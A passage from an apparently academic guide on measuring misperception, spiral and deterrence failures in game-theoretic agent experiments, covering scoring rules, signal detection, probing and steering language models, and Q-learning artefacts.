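where μ is the starting probability. As n grows, this falls back towards μ. Once it drops below the cutoff, a normal first mover tries a dovish move whatever it last saw, and peace returns unless the other player misreads that move. With the numbers above, there is a fresh start every three rounds. Acemoglu and Wolitzky compare this pattern to Colombia's civil wars, in which the Liberal and Conservative parties alternated between fighting and peace for decades after 1851.

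The timing is regular only because the players can count rounds. In a version of the model where they cannot, conflicts still start and stop, but at irregular intervals.

### How common tragic spirals are

Kydd concluded from his one-shot model that tragic spirals between security seekers are "likely to be a small proportion of observed conflicts, especially as information improves". The intuition is that better information prevents more fights between peaceful states, while states facing a hostile opponent still fight. Acemoglu and Wolitzky reply that this need not hold when players meet repeatedly and have limited memory. When false alarms are rarer, they start fewer conflicts, but each alarm is stronger evidence of a bad opponent, so the conflicts last longer.

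The size of this effect can be worked out for the same example. Suppose that 10% of players really are bad, and count a round as a conflict if either player is hawkish. The table gives the percentage of conflicts that occur between two normal players:

| False-alarm rate | Single encounter | Repeated, with one-round memory |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18% | 29% |
| 1% | 4% | 21% |

When the false-alarm rate falls from 5% to 1%, the gap between fresh starts grows from three rounds to twelve. If the rate fell further, the figure in the last column would level off at about 19%, while the figure for single encounters would approach zero.

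In this example, Kydd is right that most conflicts involve at least one bad player, but wrong that better information would make the tragic ones negligible, at least for players with short memories. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, conflict does disappear if initial mistrust and false alarms both go to zero. How common spirals are among learning agents may therefore depend on their memory as much as on how accurately they observe each other.

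### Measuring misreading in agents

An experimenter can recreate each version of the model with software agents. A language-model agent whose prompt contains only the latest round has a one-round memory. The experimenter can make misperceptions public by giving the agents a shared record of what each observed, or keep them private by using separate records. Depending on the version, the theory predicts peace, lasting conflict or cycles, but it assumes that players update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, which real agents may not do.

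To measure misreading, the experimenter can cross noise with visible intentions:

1. **Noise:** run the game with no errors, with execution errors, and with observation errors. Choose the rounds in which errors will occur before play starts, and use the same rounds in every condition.
2. **Visibility:** in half of the runs, show each agent what its counterpart intended, or really did, after both have moved. Showing it earlier would turn it into a warning.
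3. **Records:** log the intended, executed and observed action for every move.
4. **Outcome:** take the first error in each episode, before the histories diverge, and record whether the victim retaliates at its next opportunity.

Misreading is then the drop in retaliation after an accident:

M = Pr(retaliation | accident, intentions hidden) − Pr(retaliation | accident, intentions shown).

If victims retaliate after 60% of accidents when intentions are hidden and 15% when they are visible, M is 45 percentage points. The retaliation that remains when intentions are visible has some other cause, such as envy or a habit of hitting back after any loss. M is a better measure than the overall conflict rate, which also falls if visible intentions discourage deliberate attacks.

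As a check, the experimenter should script some deliberate attacks in the same rounds. If the display reduces retaliation after these attacks too, it may simply be distracting the victim or making it more passive. The error-free games provide a second check, because the display adds no information there and should have no effect.

A reinforcement-learning agent's intended action is the one its policy selects, before the environment alters it. A language model's intended action is the move in its answer, whatever reasons it gives. As with the disclosure conditions, a reinforcement-learning agent needs to see intentions in some of its training episodes.

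The explanation of errors should also be identical in every condition, because a language model may be as sensitive to its wording as people are. In a follow-up with 96 people, Rand and colleagues described the same chance of a bad outcome in two ways. Some participants read that a computer might change a player's choice, and others read that the player had chosen between two lotteries. On a scale from 1 to 7, the first group rated a bad outcome after a cooperative choice as less intentional (2.27 against 3.33).

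### Why visible intentions may not deter a greedy agent

A security-seeking Ben who retaliated only because he mistook a slip for an attack should stop once he can see the mistake. If Ana can also see that he never meant to start a fight, neither of them has a reason to continue the spiral. A greedy Ben attacks because he expects Ana to give way, and learning that she damaged his pipe by accident gives him no reason to expect more resistance.

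The experiments with people are consistent with this but can't confirm it. In the high-benefit game, Rand and colleagues estimated that 23% of players always defected when intentions were hidden and 10% when they were visible. The remaining defectors may have been greedy or merely pessimistic. The experiment can't show which, because it gave all players in a game the same payoffs rather than assigning them different motives.

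Visible intentions can also cause a deterrence failure. Suppose the greedy Ben tests Ana by drawing slightly more than his share. He assumes that an Ana who would fight for her pipe would also shut off his water for this, and that an Ana who wouldn't fight would let it pass. His perceived resolve starts at 0.3. Ana decides to overlook the extra water, but her valve closes by accident, as it does one time in eight. If Ben sees only the closed valve, his perceived resolve rises to

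(0.3 × 7/8)/(0.3 × 7/8 + 0.7 × 1/8) = 0.75.

This is well above the threshold of 0.4 in the well game, so he leaves her pipe alone. If he can also see that she meant to keep the valve open, his estimate of her resolve drops to zero and he attacks. Ana doesn't mind losing a little water but would fight for her pipe, so they end up in a conflict that the accident would have prevented if he hadn't seen her intention.

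Showing Ben's intentions to Ana should have the opposite effect, because he can no longer disguise an attack as an accident. In the deterrence game, fewer false alarms meant fewer attacks. The experimenter should therefore control separately whether Ana sees Ben's intentions and whether Ben sees Ana's, and should test both types of Ben, since showing both players' intentions at once could deter some greedy opponents while encouraging others.

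## Measuring how hostile an agent takes its counterpart to be

If Ben retaliates less once he can see that Ana's slip was an accident, he had misread it, but this doesn't show how dangerous he thought she was. A spiral failure requires Ben to overestimate Ana's hostility, and a deterrence failure requires him to underestimate her resolve. Experimenters have to measure both beliefs, because Ana's valve makes her seem both more hostile and more resolved. If they only ask Ben how threatening Ana is, he might answer "8 out of 10" because he expects her to attack him, or because he expects her to hit back hard if he attacks her.

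Two separate questions avoid this ambiguity:

- **Attributed hostility:** if you leave Ana alone, how likely is she to attack you?
- **Perceived resolve:** if you attack Ana, how likely is she to fight back?

Asking what Ben thinks Ana wants is also useful, because he may believe she prefers peace and still expect her to attack out of fear of him.

Each game reveals the answer to only one of the two main questions, because Ben either attacks or waits. If the experimenter scores Ben's estimates of resolve only when he attacks, the sample will consist mostly of Anas he thought were weak. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) describes a similar problem in a chess variant where a language model must guess which piece is the hidden Regent. One of the paper's measures compares the model's stated probability with the truth only when the model captures a piece. But pieces that are easy to capture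 are less likely to be the Regent, so captures are not a fair sample of the model's beliefs. In the well game, the experimenter can avoid the problem by checking every estimate against Ana's script or trained policy, whether Ben attacks or waits.

### Rewarding honest probabilities

The most direct method is to ask Ben how likely Ana is to attack and reward him for accuracy, but some reward formulas encourage him to misreport his belief. Suppose he thinks Ana is 40% likely to attack, and the experimenter gives him a reward of 1 minus the distance between his report and the outcome (1 if she attacks, 0 if she doesn't). His expected reward is 0.52 if he reports 0.4 and 0.6 if he reports 0, so he does better by claiming to be certain she won't attack.

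A *proper scoring rule* is a payment that an agent maximises, on average, by reporting what it believes. The quadratic rule pays 1 − (h − y)², where h is the report and y is the outcome. If Ben's real belief is q, his expected payment is

1 − q(1 − q) − (h − q)²,

which is highest when h = q. With a belief of 0.4, he now expects 0.76 for an honest report and 0.6 for reporting 0.

However, the incentive is weak near the truth. Reporting 0.2 instead of 0.4 lowers Ben's payment by only 0.04 on average, although those beliefs lie on opposite sides of the threshold of 0.3 at which the security-seeking Ben attacks. An agent that dislikes risk may also shade its reports towards 0.5, which pays 0.75 whatever happens. It may even exaggerate the danger to insure itself against an attack by Ana. Choosing at random afterwards whether to pay for the game or the forecast removes most of the incentive to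 use the report as insurance. A yes-or-no guess, like the ones Yoder and Haynes paid their players to make about their partners' types, is simpler but shows only which side of 50% the belief is on.

A reinforcement-learning agent can learn to report probabilities if the experimenter adds a score for accuracy to its reward. A language model told "you will be paid for accuracy" receives no payment, and the sentence may have no effect or only make its answers sound more careful. The experimenter can compare reports made with and without the sentence and check both against the truth.

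Asking an agent to estimate the chance of an attack can also change its later behavior, because the question may make it more suspicious. Experimenters can avoid this by questioning a copy of the agent. Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) did this with a simulated town of language-model agents in *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*. They duplicated an agent's current memory and context, put attitude questions to the duplicate and let the original continue undisturbed.

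### Questionnaires about ambiguous events

To measure how readily people see hostility, psychologists have long described an unpleasant event to them and asked why it happened. Combs, Penn and colleagues (2007) developed one such test for research on paranoia in *The Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire (AIHQ)*. They wrote 25 short scenes with a bad outcome, such as teenagers starting to laugh as you walk past them, and asked 200 students to rate each from 1 (accidental) to 7 (intentional). They kept the five scenes rated most intentional, the five rated most accidental and the five closest to the midpoint.

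People taking the AIHQ imagine each scene happening to them and write down why the other person acted that way. They rate how deliberate the act was, how angry it would make them and how much they would blame the other person, then write how they would respond. Two raters score how hostile each reason is and how aggressive each response is, both from 1 to 5. In a sample of 322 students, the average hostility score was 1.1 for accidental scenes, 2.5 for ambiguous ones and 3.5 for intentional ones. Answers to the ambiguous scenes were the most consistently related to paranoia.

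An experimenter could write similar scenes for the well. Ben might find his pipe cracked after a frost, find it cracked with Ana's spade lying nearby, or watch her strike it. The separate scores for hostility and aggression are useful here, because a greedy Ben may plan to attack without thinking that Ana meant any harm. Experimenters should not copy the AIHQ's combined "blame" score, which averages perceived intent, anger and blame. Combs and colleagues combined these ratings because they were closely correlated in people, but the correlation may not hold in software agents.

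The AIHQ does not measure perceived resolve, so an experiment needs other scenes to measure it. For example, Ben draws more than his share and Ana says nothing, which may be because she is afraid of him or because she hasn't noticed.

Scoring the written answers is slow, and language models can do much of it. Lyu, Combs and colleagues (2025), in *Automated scoring of the Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire*, used answers from 85 people with traumatic brain injuries and 85 without. They fine-tuned two models on half of the participants and tested them on the other half. The table gives the correlations with human hostility scores in the test half:

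| Scorer | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Flan-T5-Large | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The two human raters' scores correlated at 0.88 with each other. The comparison slightly favors the models, because Lyu and colleagues compared the models' scores with the average of the two raters' scores, which is less noisy than either rater's alone. In a second set of answers, from undergraduates, the fine-tuned models' correlations on ambiguous scenes were 0.75 and 0.70, compared with 0.87 between the human raters. Answers written by software agents may differ even more from the training data, so human raters should score a sample of those answers too.

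A questionnaire shows which of two agents is more suspicious, but not which is right, because an ambiguous scene has no correct answer. The AIHQ, or articles about it, may also be in a language model's training data. And models' answers about written scenes may not predict how they judge motives elsewhere. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, tested whether models discount recommendations from people with something to gain. When the scenarios were short and controlled, the inferences of models that answered without extended reasoning correlated at more than 0.78 with those of an ideal reasoner. With 300 real sponsored segments from YouTube videos, the correlation was below 0.2. The questionnaire's scenes should therefore look as much as possible like what the agent sees in the game.

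### Inferring beliefs from choices

Economists often prefer to infer beliefs from what people do. The security-seeking Ben should strike first when his attributed hostility exceeds c/L, the cost of striking divided by the loss from being attacked. If L is 10, a Ben who strikes when it costs 3 but not when it costs 5 must put the chance of an attack between 30% and 50%. For the greedy Ben, the experimenter can vary the gain from an unopposed attack. If resistance costs him 6, and he attacks for a gain of 4 but not for a gain of 2, he must put the chance of resistance, his perceived resolve, between 25% and 40%.

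This method doesn't require Ben to describe anything, but it assumes that the experimenter knows how much he cares about each outcome. A Ben who expects an attack with probability 0.2 and hates losing his water twice as much as the payoffs imply will behave exactly like one who puts the probability at 0.4. The tests with fully informed agents described earlier can detect this, because they show where an agent switches when it knows the true probabilities. Ben's fear also cannot explain his attack if the attack is the only evidence of the fear, so it is better to infer his belief from a separate decision, such as how much he would pay for a padlock.

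This method looks worse for language models, because their choices often do not follow from their beliefs. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had three open models play repeated games against an opponent with a fixed strategy. They estimated each model's beliefs about the opponent from its internal activity, then calculated the best reply to those beliefs. This reply would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. The models also made poor use of the beliefs they stated, and some choices reflected a preference for one action's letter label over the other's.

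A good choice can also come from a wrong belief. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) studied a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Against an opponent that moved at random, the model correctly named the opponent's strategy only 26% of the time, but its average probability of choosing the best action was 87%. The model tended to defect when unsure, and defection is the best reply to random play. An experimenter looking only at its moves might have concluded that it understood its opponent well.

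### Prediction heads in reinforcement-learning agents

The agents of Leibo and colleagues had no explicit opinion of their rivals. An experimenter can supply one by adding an *opponent-prediction head*, an extra output of the agent's network that learns to predict the counterpart. If the head gives probability h to an attack, training reduces the loss

−[y ln h + (1 − y) ln(1 − h)],

where y is again 1 if the attack happens. This is a proper scoring rule too, so with enough data the head should approach the real frequency of attacks in situations that the network cannot tell apart. Ben needs one head for whether Ana attacks if he waits, and another for whether she resists if he attacks. Both should look ahead to the end of the episode, because a head that predicts only the next move will miss an attack that Ana is preparing for later.

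The second head may have almost no data to learn from. Once a greedy Ben has learned to leave armed Anas alone, he sees them resist only when he attacks one at random during training. His head will still output a number for armed Anas, but that number may be mostly a guess based on unarmed ones. The experimenter can fix this by forcing Ben to attack in a small, randomly chosen share of episodes and using the results to train only the head.

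Adding a head can also change the agent. If the head shares layers with the part of the network that chooses actions, learning to predict Ana may make Ben better at responding to her, and he is then no longer the agent the experimenter set out to study. Blocking the head's training signal from reaching the shared layers prevents this, but the head then shows only what someone could predict from the information in Ben's network, which his policy may never use.

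### Separating insensitivity from bias

If the measurements show that Ana often misjudges Ben, she may be unable to tell greedy Bens from security-seeking ones, or she may tell them apart fairly well but lean towards suspicion. *Signal detection theory*, which psychologists use to study judgements under uncertainty, separates these problems using two rates. The *hit rate* H is how often she calls a greedy Ben greedy, and the *false-alarm rate* F is how often she calls a security-seeking Ben greedy.

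The simplest version of the theory assumes that Ana's evidence about each type follows a bell curve, with equal spread for both types, and that she calls Ben greedy when the evidence passes some cutoff. Her *sensitivity*, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two curves, and her *bias*, c, is the distance of her cutoff from the point midway between them:

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)],

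where z converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a standard bell curve. A negative c means that she leans towards calling Ben greedy.

Take two Anas who each judge 100 Bens of each type. Each is firm with those she thinks greedy and conciliatory with the others. The last two columns use the invented conflict rates from the crossed design:

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | Conflicts after wrongly firm choices | Conflicts after wrongly conciliatory choices |
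|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious Ana | 80% | 40% | 1.1 | −0.29 | 20 | 13 |
| Trusting Ana | 60% | 20% | 1.1 | +0.29 | 10 | 26 |

Both Anas are right about 140 of the 200 Bens, so their accuracy is the same. Their conflict totals are also close (65 and 67, including conflicts that follow correct judgements). But the suspicious Ana provokes twice as many frightened Bens, and the trusting one conciliates twice as many aggressors. An Ana with a hit rate of 55% and a false-alarm rate of 45% has no bias, but her d′ is only 0.25. She needs better information, because telling her to be more or less trusting would only exchange one kind of mistake for the other.

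A biased cutoff can be the best one for a given population. If both errors are equally harmful, the best value of c is ln[(1 − p)/p]/d′, where p is the proportion of greedy Bens. The suspicious Ana's cutoff is right for a population in which 58% are greedy, and the trusting Ana's for one in which 42% are. Experimenters should therefore compare c with its best value for the population in which the agent trained.

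The same analysis works for Ben's judgements of Ana, but the runs from the crossed design aren't enough on their own. Every Ana in those runs prefers peace and would fight back, so Ben has no hostile Ana to detect and no weak one to mistake for a strong one. The experimenter has to add runs with hostile Anas and weak ones, and calculate d′ and c separately for hostility and resolve.

It also helps to calculate these measures separately for armed and unarmed Anas. In the earlier population of 100 Anas, 16 of the 20 who intended to attack had fitted valves, as had 24 of the other 80. A Ben who calls every valve owner hostile has a hit rate of 80%, a false-alarm rate of 30% and a respectable d′ of 1.4. But he cannot distinguish at all between valve owners who intend to attack and those who do not, which he would need to do to avoid a spiral failure.

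A hit rate of 100% or a false-alarm rate of 0% makes d′ infinite. This can easily happen with language models that give the same answer every time. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of trials used to calculate each rate.

### Reading a language model's activations

If the experimenter can run a language model on their own computers, they can also look inside it. As the model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called *activations*. A *linear probe* is a simple formula that turns these activations, x, into a probability:

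1/(1 + e^−(w·x + b)).

The experimenter fits the weights w and the constant b on labelled examples while leaving the model unchanged. Probes require access to the activations, so outsiders cannot probe models that companies offer only through an online service.

The labels determine what the probe measures. Sobotka and colleagues labelled each game with the truth, such as the opponent's actual strategy or hidden card. Their probes were more accurate than the models' own verbal answers for four of the five facts they tested. They also trained formulas as simple as the probes on the game history, without using the model. These formulas did little better than chance at predicting the opponent's type, so the model must have done some of the inference. They came close to the probes at predicting the opponent's strategy, which is unsurprising because it can be estimated by counting moves.

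Labels based on Ana's real type are a problem for studying misperception, because they train the probe to find whatever information the model has about that type, even if Ben acts on a mistaken view of her. The probe could correctly classify Ana as peaceful while Ben attacks because he believes she isn't. A probe for attributed hostility should instead be trained on texts that state a motive outright, then used to estimate which motive the model attributes in an unclear case.

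Tirapongprasert and colleagues cut off the model's written reasoning after each sentence, asked it which of five strategies the opponent was following, and recorded the probability of each answer. This avoided training a probe on labels. Against a tit-for-tat opponent, the average probability of the right answer fell from 0.56 in the first ten rounds to 0.43 in the last ten, while the model's probability of defecting rose from 0.55 to 0.73. As mutual defections accumulated, the model increasingly mistook an opponent that was copying its moves for one that always defects.

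This closely resembles a spiral, but the mistake may have been unavoidable. The model was given only the last ten rounds, and after ten rounds of mutual defection the two strategies look identical. That cannot explain every case, however, because in 94.6% of the rounds where the model ended with the wrong answer about tit-for-tat, it had favoured the right one earlier in its reasoning.

They also looked for words that the activations made likely even when the model did not write them. Words such as "exploit" and "exploited" often appeared this way, in one case 605 tokens (words or pieces of words) before the model wrote about exploitation. These words may reflect greed at least as much as fear of the opponent, because they appeared most often against random players and unconditional cooperators, and least often against an opponent that always defected.

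### Whether models see too little malice

Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, trained their probes on stated motives. They gave Gemma 4 12B, an open model, a story about a physician, Dr Bauer, who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatments that never took place. Depending on the version, he tells nobody, the clinic's compliance office, the authorities or a national newspaper. The model played a series of imaginary members of the German public and rated 12 statements about Bauer's motives from 1 to 6, covering duty, concern for others, self-interest and the wish to harm.

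Wu and Shi compared the model's ratings with those of 867 people from earlier studies. In every version, the model rated the wish to harm 0.47 to 0.97 points lower than people did. When Bauer reported the fraud, the model also rated his self-interest lower and his concern for others higher. Nine other models, including four recent Claude models, also rated his malice lower than people did when he reported the fraud.

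The low ratings could mean that the model did not see malice, or that it saw malice and had learned not to mention it. Testing this required putting the probe's readings and the model's ratings on one scale:

1. Wu and Shi wrote 70 everyday events in four versions each, which differed only in the sentence that gave the person's motive.
2. They trained one probe for each motive to recognise the texts that stated it, and applied it at the point where the model was about to give its rating.
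3. At the same point, they calculated the model's rating as the average of the digits 1 to 6, weighted by the probability of each.
4. They rescaled both measures so that texts stating the motive averaged 1 and texts stating its opposite averaged 0. Harm was paired with duty, and self-interest with concern for others.

Most of the texts concerned quite different settings, such as sport or family life, so the probes could not simply recognise medical fraud. The table gives the results for the two versions that Wu and Shi had chosen in advance for their main test:

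| Motive | Compliance office: probe | Compliance office: rating | Authorities: probe | Authorities: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wish to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 | 0.66 | 1.26 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.75 |

For the two selfish or hostile motives, the probe readings and the ratings were close, and the 95% intervals on the differences included zero. The model therefore seems to have represented malice only weakly, rather than suppressing it in its answers. For duty and concern, the ratings were far above the probe readings, so the model's answers overstated how strongly it represented these motives.

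Low readings are informative only if the probe can detect malice. When the story said that Bauer wanted to harm his colleague, the probe reading rose to between 0.90 and 1.01. A sentence that only gave him a grudge raised the probe reading by 0.24 and the rating by 0.20. In a similar story where people and the model explained the motive in their own words, 8.5% to 16.3% of people mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass, depending on the version, compared with at most 1% of the model's answers. Adding a grudge raised the model's share to between 55% and 93%, so the model could attribute malice when the story gave a reason for it.

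The evidence against suppression is weaker for self-interest. A sentence about rivalry for a job raised the model's self-interest rating by 0.50 but the probe reading by only 0.03, so the self-interest probe apparently missed a motive the model had inferred. For the wish to harm, both estimated differences lie at the edge of their intervals (one is −0.12, in an interval from −0.12 to 0.06), and a little suppression remains possible.

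This story differs greatly from a conflict between agents, because the model judged a whistleblower who had done nothing to it and answered on behalf of an imaginary person. Nobody knows Bauer's real motive, so seeing less malice than people do is not necessarily an error, and hit and false-alarm rates can't be calculated. Wu and Shi could take internal readings from only one fairly small model, and they acknowledge that other models might arrive at the same ratings differently. If the pattern carried over to the well game, such a model might start fewer spirals but conciliate more aggressors. The study did not measure perceived resolve, so it does not show whether the model would underestimate a defender's resolve.

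### From a reading to a cause

Even an accurate probe does not show that a belief caused an attack. Suppose the probe reads high hostility whenever Ana has a valve, and Ben attacks whenever Ana has a valve. He may have attacked because he thought her dangerous. But the word "valve" might also have triggered the attack directly, while the probe picked up an idea that played no part in his decision. To find out, the experimenter has to change the representation and see whether Ben's choice changes. The usual method is *steering*, which adds a chosen list of numbers, v, to the model's activations while it works:

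x′ = x + αv,

where α sets the strength.

Abdurahman and colleagues used steering to study perceived threat in a simulated town of 25 agents, split into two groups and all running on a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. They compared the model's average activations for short scenes with and without a threat from the other group, and found separate patterns for *realistic* threats (to safety and resources) and *symbolic* threats (to values and traditions). They found a third pattern by comparing hostile with non-hostile responses.

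Steering towards the hostile pattern raised the average hostility of the model's responses from 1.63 to 4.44 on a five-point scale, an increase of 5.2 standard deviations. Steering with patterns from the threat statements used in the simulation raised it much less, by 0.55 standard deviations for realistic threat and 0.78 for symbolic threat. Abdurahman and colleagues suggest that the threat patterns may have carried over details of the original statements and obscured the new situation.

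The hostile pattern is a tendency to behave aggressively, not a belief that someone else is aggressive, so its large effect does not show that fear causes attacks. The threat patterns are closer to attributed hostility, but the experimenters created the sense of threat by repeatedly inserting statements such as "You strongly feel physically threatened by Group B" into the agents' memories. The study provides some evidence that perceived threat makes a model more hostile, but because the agents did not infer the threat from the other group's behavior, it cannot show how a defensive move comes to look threatening.

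Information that a probe can read may also have little effect on behaviour. When Sobotka and colleagues steered models towards a different belief about the opponent's strategy, play moved in the expected direction in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. In a poker game, one model's result was close to chance. Failed steering doesn't prove that the belief is irrelevant, though, because the best direction for detecting a belief may not be the one that changes it. In Wu and Shi's study, steering along the harm probe's weights hardly changed the ratings until it was strong enough to stop the model from answering with a number. Adding most of the difference between the average activations for harm texts and duty texts brought the harm rating up to the human level, but it also raised the ratings for self-interest and concern for others, so the change was not specific to malice.

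The two types of Ben provide a way to check what steering has changed, because each type's choice in the well game depends on only one of the two beliefs. The predictions are therefore:

| What steering increases | Security-seeking Ben | Greedy Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Attributed hostility | Attacks more | Little change |
| Perceived resolve | Little change | Attacks less |
| General aggressiveness | Attacks more | Attacks more |

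The experimenter should start from situations where each Ben attacks about half the time, so that his attack rate can rise or fall. The experimenter should also discard any steering strength that makes the answers incoherent. If steering along a supposed hostility direction makes both Bens attack more, it has probably changed their willingness to fight rather than their opinion of Ana.

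## Ruling out conflict produced by the training process

An experimenter should check whether Ben's beliefs contributed to his attack before asking what those beliefs were. Reinforcement learning can produce attacks, retaliation and long feuds between agents that have no beliefs about each other, because agents sometimes act at random and each one learns by interacting with a partner that is also changing.

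### Random moves and the partner's response

*Exploration noise* is the random moves that a learning agent makes to try out alternatives. It differs from action noise, which the experimenter imposes. Suppose Ana and Ben each have two actions and choose at random in 10% of steps. Half of those choices match what the agent would have done anyway, so each agent makes an unintended move in 5% of steps. The chance that at least one of them makes an unintended move in a given step is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%.

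The damage depends on how the partner responds. Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, studied agents that play a repeated prisoner's dilemma and remember only the last round. When exploration is rare, learning can settle on only three strategies. The first always defects. The second, a version of *grim trigger* with one-round memory, cooperates only if both players just cooperated. The third, *win-stay, lose-shift*, cooperates if both players just made the same move and otherwise defects.

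When agents explore 10% of the time, two win-stay, lose-shift players respond to a slip by defecting together once and then going back to cooperating. Two grim-trigger players keep defecting until both cooperate by accident in the same round, which takes 400 rounds on average. As a result, the win-stay, lose-shift pair cooperates in 82% of rounds and the grim-trigger pair in only 2.5%. Two agents that always cooperated except when exploring would both cooperate in 90%. In the grim-trigger pair, random moves alone lower cooperation by about 10 percentage points, and retaliation lowers it by another 88. The record would look like a spiral failure, although neither agent had misread a defensive move.

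### Estimates that lag behind a changing partner

Ben's best action depends on what Ana does, and Ana is learning too. Her behavior may have changed by the time Ben has learned how to respond to it. Researchers call such an environment *non-stationary*.

The following run uses *Q-learning*, the update rule given earlier for the apple-gathering agents. Ana and Ben repeatedly play a prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Neither can see or remember the other's moves. Each keeps an estimate for cooperating (C) and another for defecting (D), and chooses the action with the higher estimate. To keep the arithmetic short, the learning rate is 0.5 and future rewards are ignored, so the estimate for the chosen action moves halfway towards the latest reward and the other estimate stays the same.

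After a period of cooperation, both agents value C at 3 and D at 2.5. Ana then defects at random. She receives 5 and Ben receives 0, so the updates are

Ana: Q(D) ← 2.5 + 0.5(5 − 2.5) = 3.75

Ben: Q(C) ← 3 + 0.5(0 − 3) = 1.5.

Defection now looks better to both of them. With no further random moves, the run continues like this:

| Round | Ana's move | Ben's move | Rewards (Ana, Ben) | Ana's new estimates (C, D) | Ben's new estimates (C, D) |
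|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D (random) | C | 5, 0 | 3.00, 3.75 | 1.50, 2.50 |
| 2 | D | D | 1, 1 | 3.00, 2.38 | 1.50, 1.75 |
| 3 | C | D | 0, 5 | 1.50, 2.38 | 1.50, 3.38 |
| 4 | D | D | 1, 1 | 1.50, 1.69 | 1.50, 2.19 |
| 5 | D | D | 1, 1 | 1.50, 1.34 | 1.50, 1.59 |
| 6 | C | D | 0, 5 | 0.75, 1.34 | 1.50, 3.30 |

Ben tries cooperating in round 10, but Ana defects, and from round 11 both defect for good.

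Ben has no representation of Ana, although their moves look like an attack, retaliation, and two peace offers from Ana that Ben exploited. He defected in round 2 because cooperating had just earned him nothing, and his low estimate for cooperating stayed out of date because he had stopped trying it.

Security-seeking agents can have the same problem. With the stag-hunt payoffs used earlier (R = 4, T = 3, P = 1, S = 0) and starting estimates of 4 for C and 2.5 for D, Ana's slip makes Ben defect in round 2. Both then defect in round 3 and return to cooperation in round 4. Neither agent holds any belief about the other, yet this looks like a short spiral between agents that prefer peace.

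When agents learn more slowly, the lag can produce cycles that take far longer to appear. *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss, 2025) used the same prisoner's dilemma payoffs with a learning rate of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.8. Its agents were also memoryless, and usually but not always chose the action with the higher estimate. In one run, the agents appeared to settle on mutual cooperation, but cooperation broke down after about two million steps, and they eventually began cycling indefinitely.

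The cycles come from uneven updating. An agent that nearly always defects rarely tries cooperating, so its estimate for cooperating is slow to catch up. Once it does, the agent cooperates more, which makes defection more profitable for its partner, and the partner almost stops cooperating. The two agents have swapped roles, and the process starts again. An experimenter who ended that run after one million steps would have reported peace, while one who ended it during the cycles might have called either agent the aggressor, depending on the moment.

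Even the exploration rate can decide whether peace or conflict is more common. In *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, Meylahn and Schäfer (2026) kept exploration and learning constant, so their agents never settled permanently on one strategy. They measured how much time the agents spent in each. As a rule of thumb, they predict that cooperation dominates when the discount factor is above

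δ* = 2(T + P − R − S) / {(1 − ε)[2(R − P) − ε(T + R − P − S)]},

where ε is the exploration rate. With T = 1, R = 0.8, P = 0.1 and S = 0, this threshold is 0.54 at 10% exploration and 0.71 at 20%. Agents with a discount factor of 0.65 should therefore mostly cooperate at the lower exploration rate and mostly defect at the higher one, even though their payoffs are the same. The rule ignores much of the learning process, but it predicted the dominant behaviour in simulations well, with accuracy scores (macro F1) of 0.85 to 0.95 out of 1.

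Noise in learning doesn't always cause conflict. Barfuss and Meylahn compared ordinary, noisy learning with an idealised version that based every update on exact averages instead of a limited sample of experience. The idealised agents learned win-stay, lose-shift from at most 40–50% of starting estimates, while noisy learning raised the figure to over 80%. They suggest that this strategy withstands fluctuations better than the other two, so agents drift into it and tend to stay. Smoothing the learning process to remove artefacts might therefore increase conflict.

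### The dispute over pricing algorithms

Economists have a similar dispute about software that sets prices. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) trained pairs of Q-learning agents to act as competing firms. The agents learned, without communicating, to charge more than the competitive price. When the experimenters forced one firm to undercut the other for one period, the other cut its price too, and both then returned to high prices. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the threat of punishment sustained the collusion. High prices correspond to peace in the well game, and a price war corresponds to a fight.

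Critics doubt that the price cuts are punishment. Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, found that price rises also set off price wars, and that agents could settle on outcomes worse than the competitive one and penalise departures from them. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, identified a cause of collusion that is specific to learning algorithms and needs no punishment. The two agents' estimates become correlated because each joint move affects both. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) describes as "spurious" any collusion between algorithms that have no memory and so cannot punish a rival for its past prices.

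Recent papers still disagree about whether the learned behaviour is a real punishment scheme. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) treats it as one and looks for ways to dismantle it. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, reproduced the original result with 1,024 pairs of agents, tested the trained agents in several ways, and concluded that no such scheme was present. Their tests are also useful for the well game.

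### Checks to run, in order

The experimenter can freeze both agents' policies, so that the agents stop learning but keep playing. If a cycle of attacks disappears, learning was driving it. If the fighting continues, it comes from the policies the agents have already learned or from exploration. A pair that cycles during training may look peaceful or warlike depending on when it is frozen, so the experimenter should freeze copies from many points in training.

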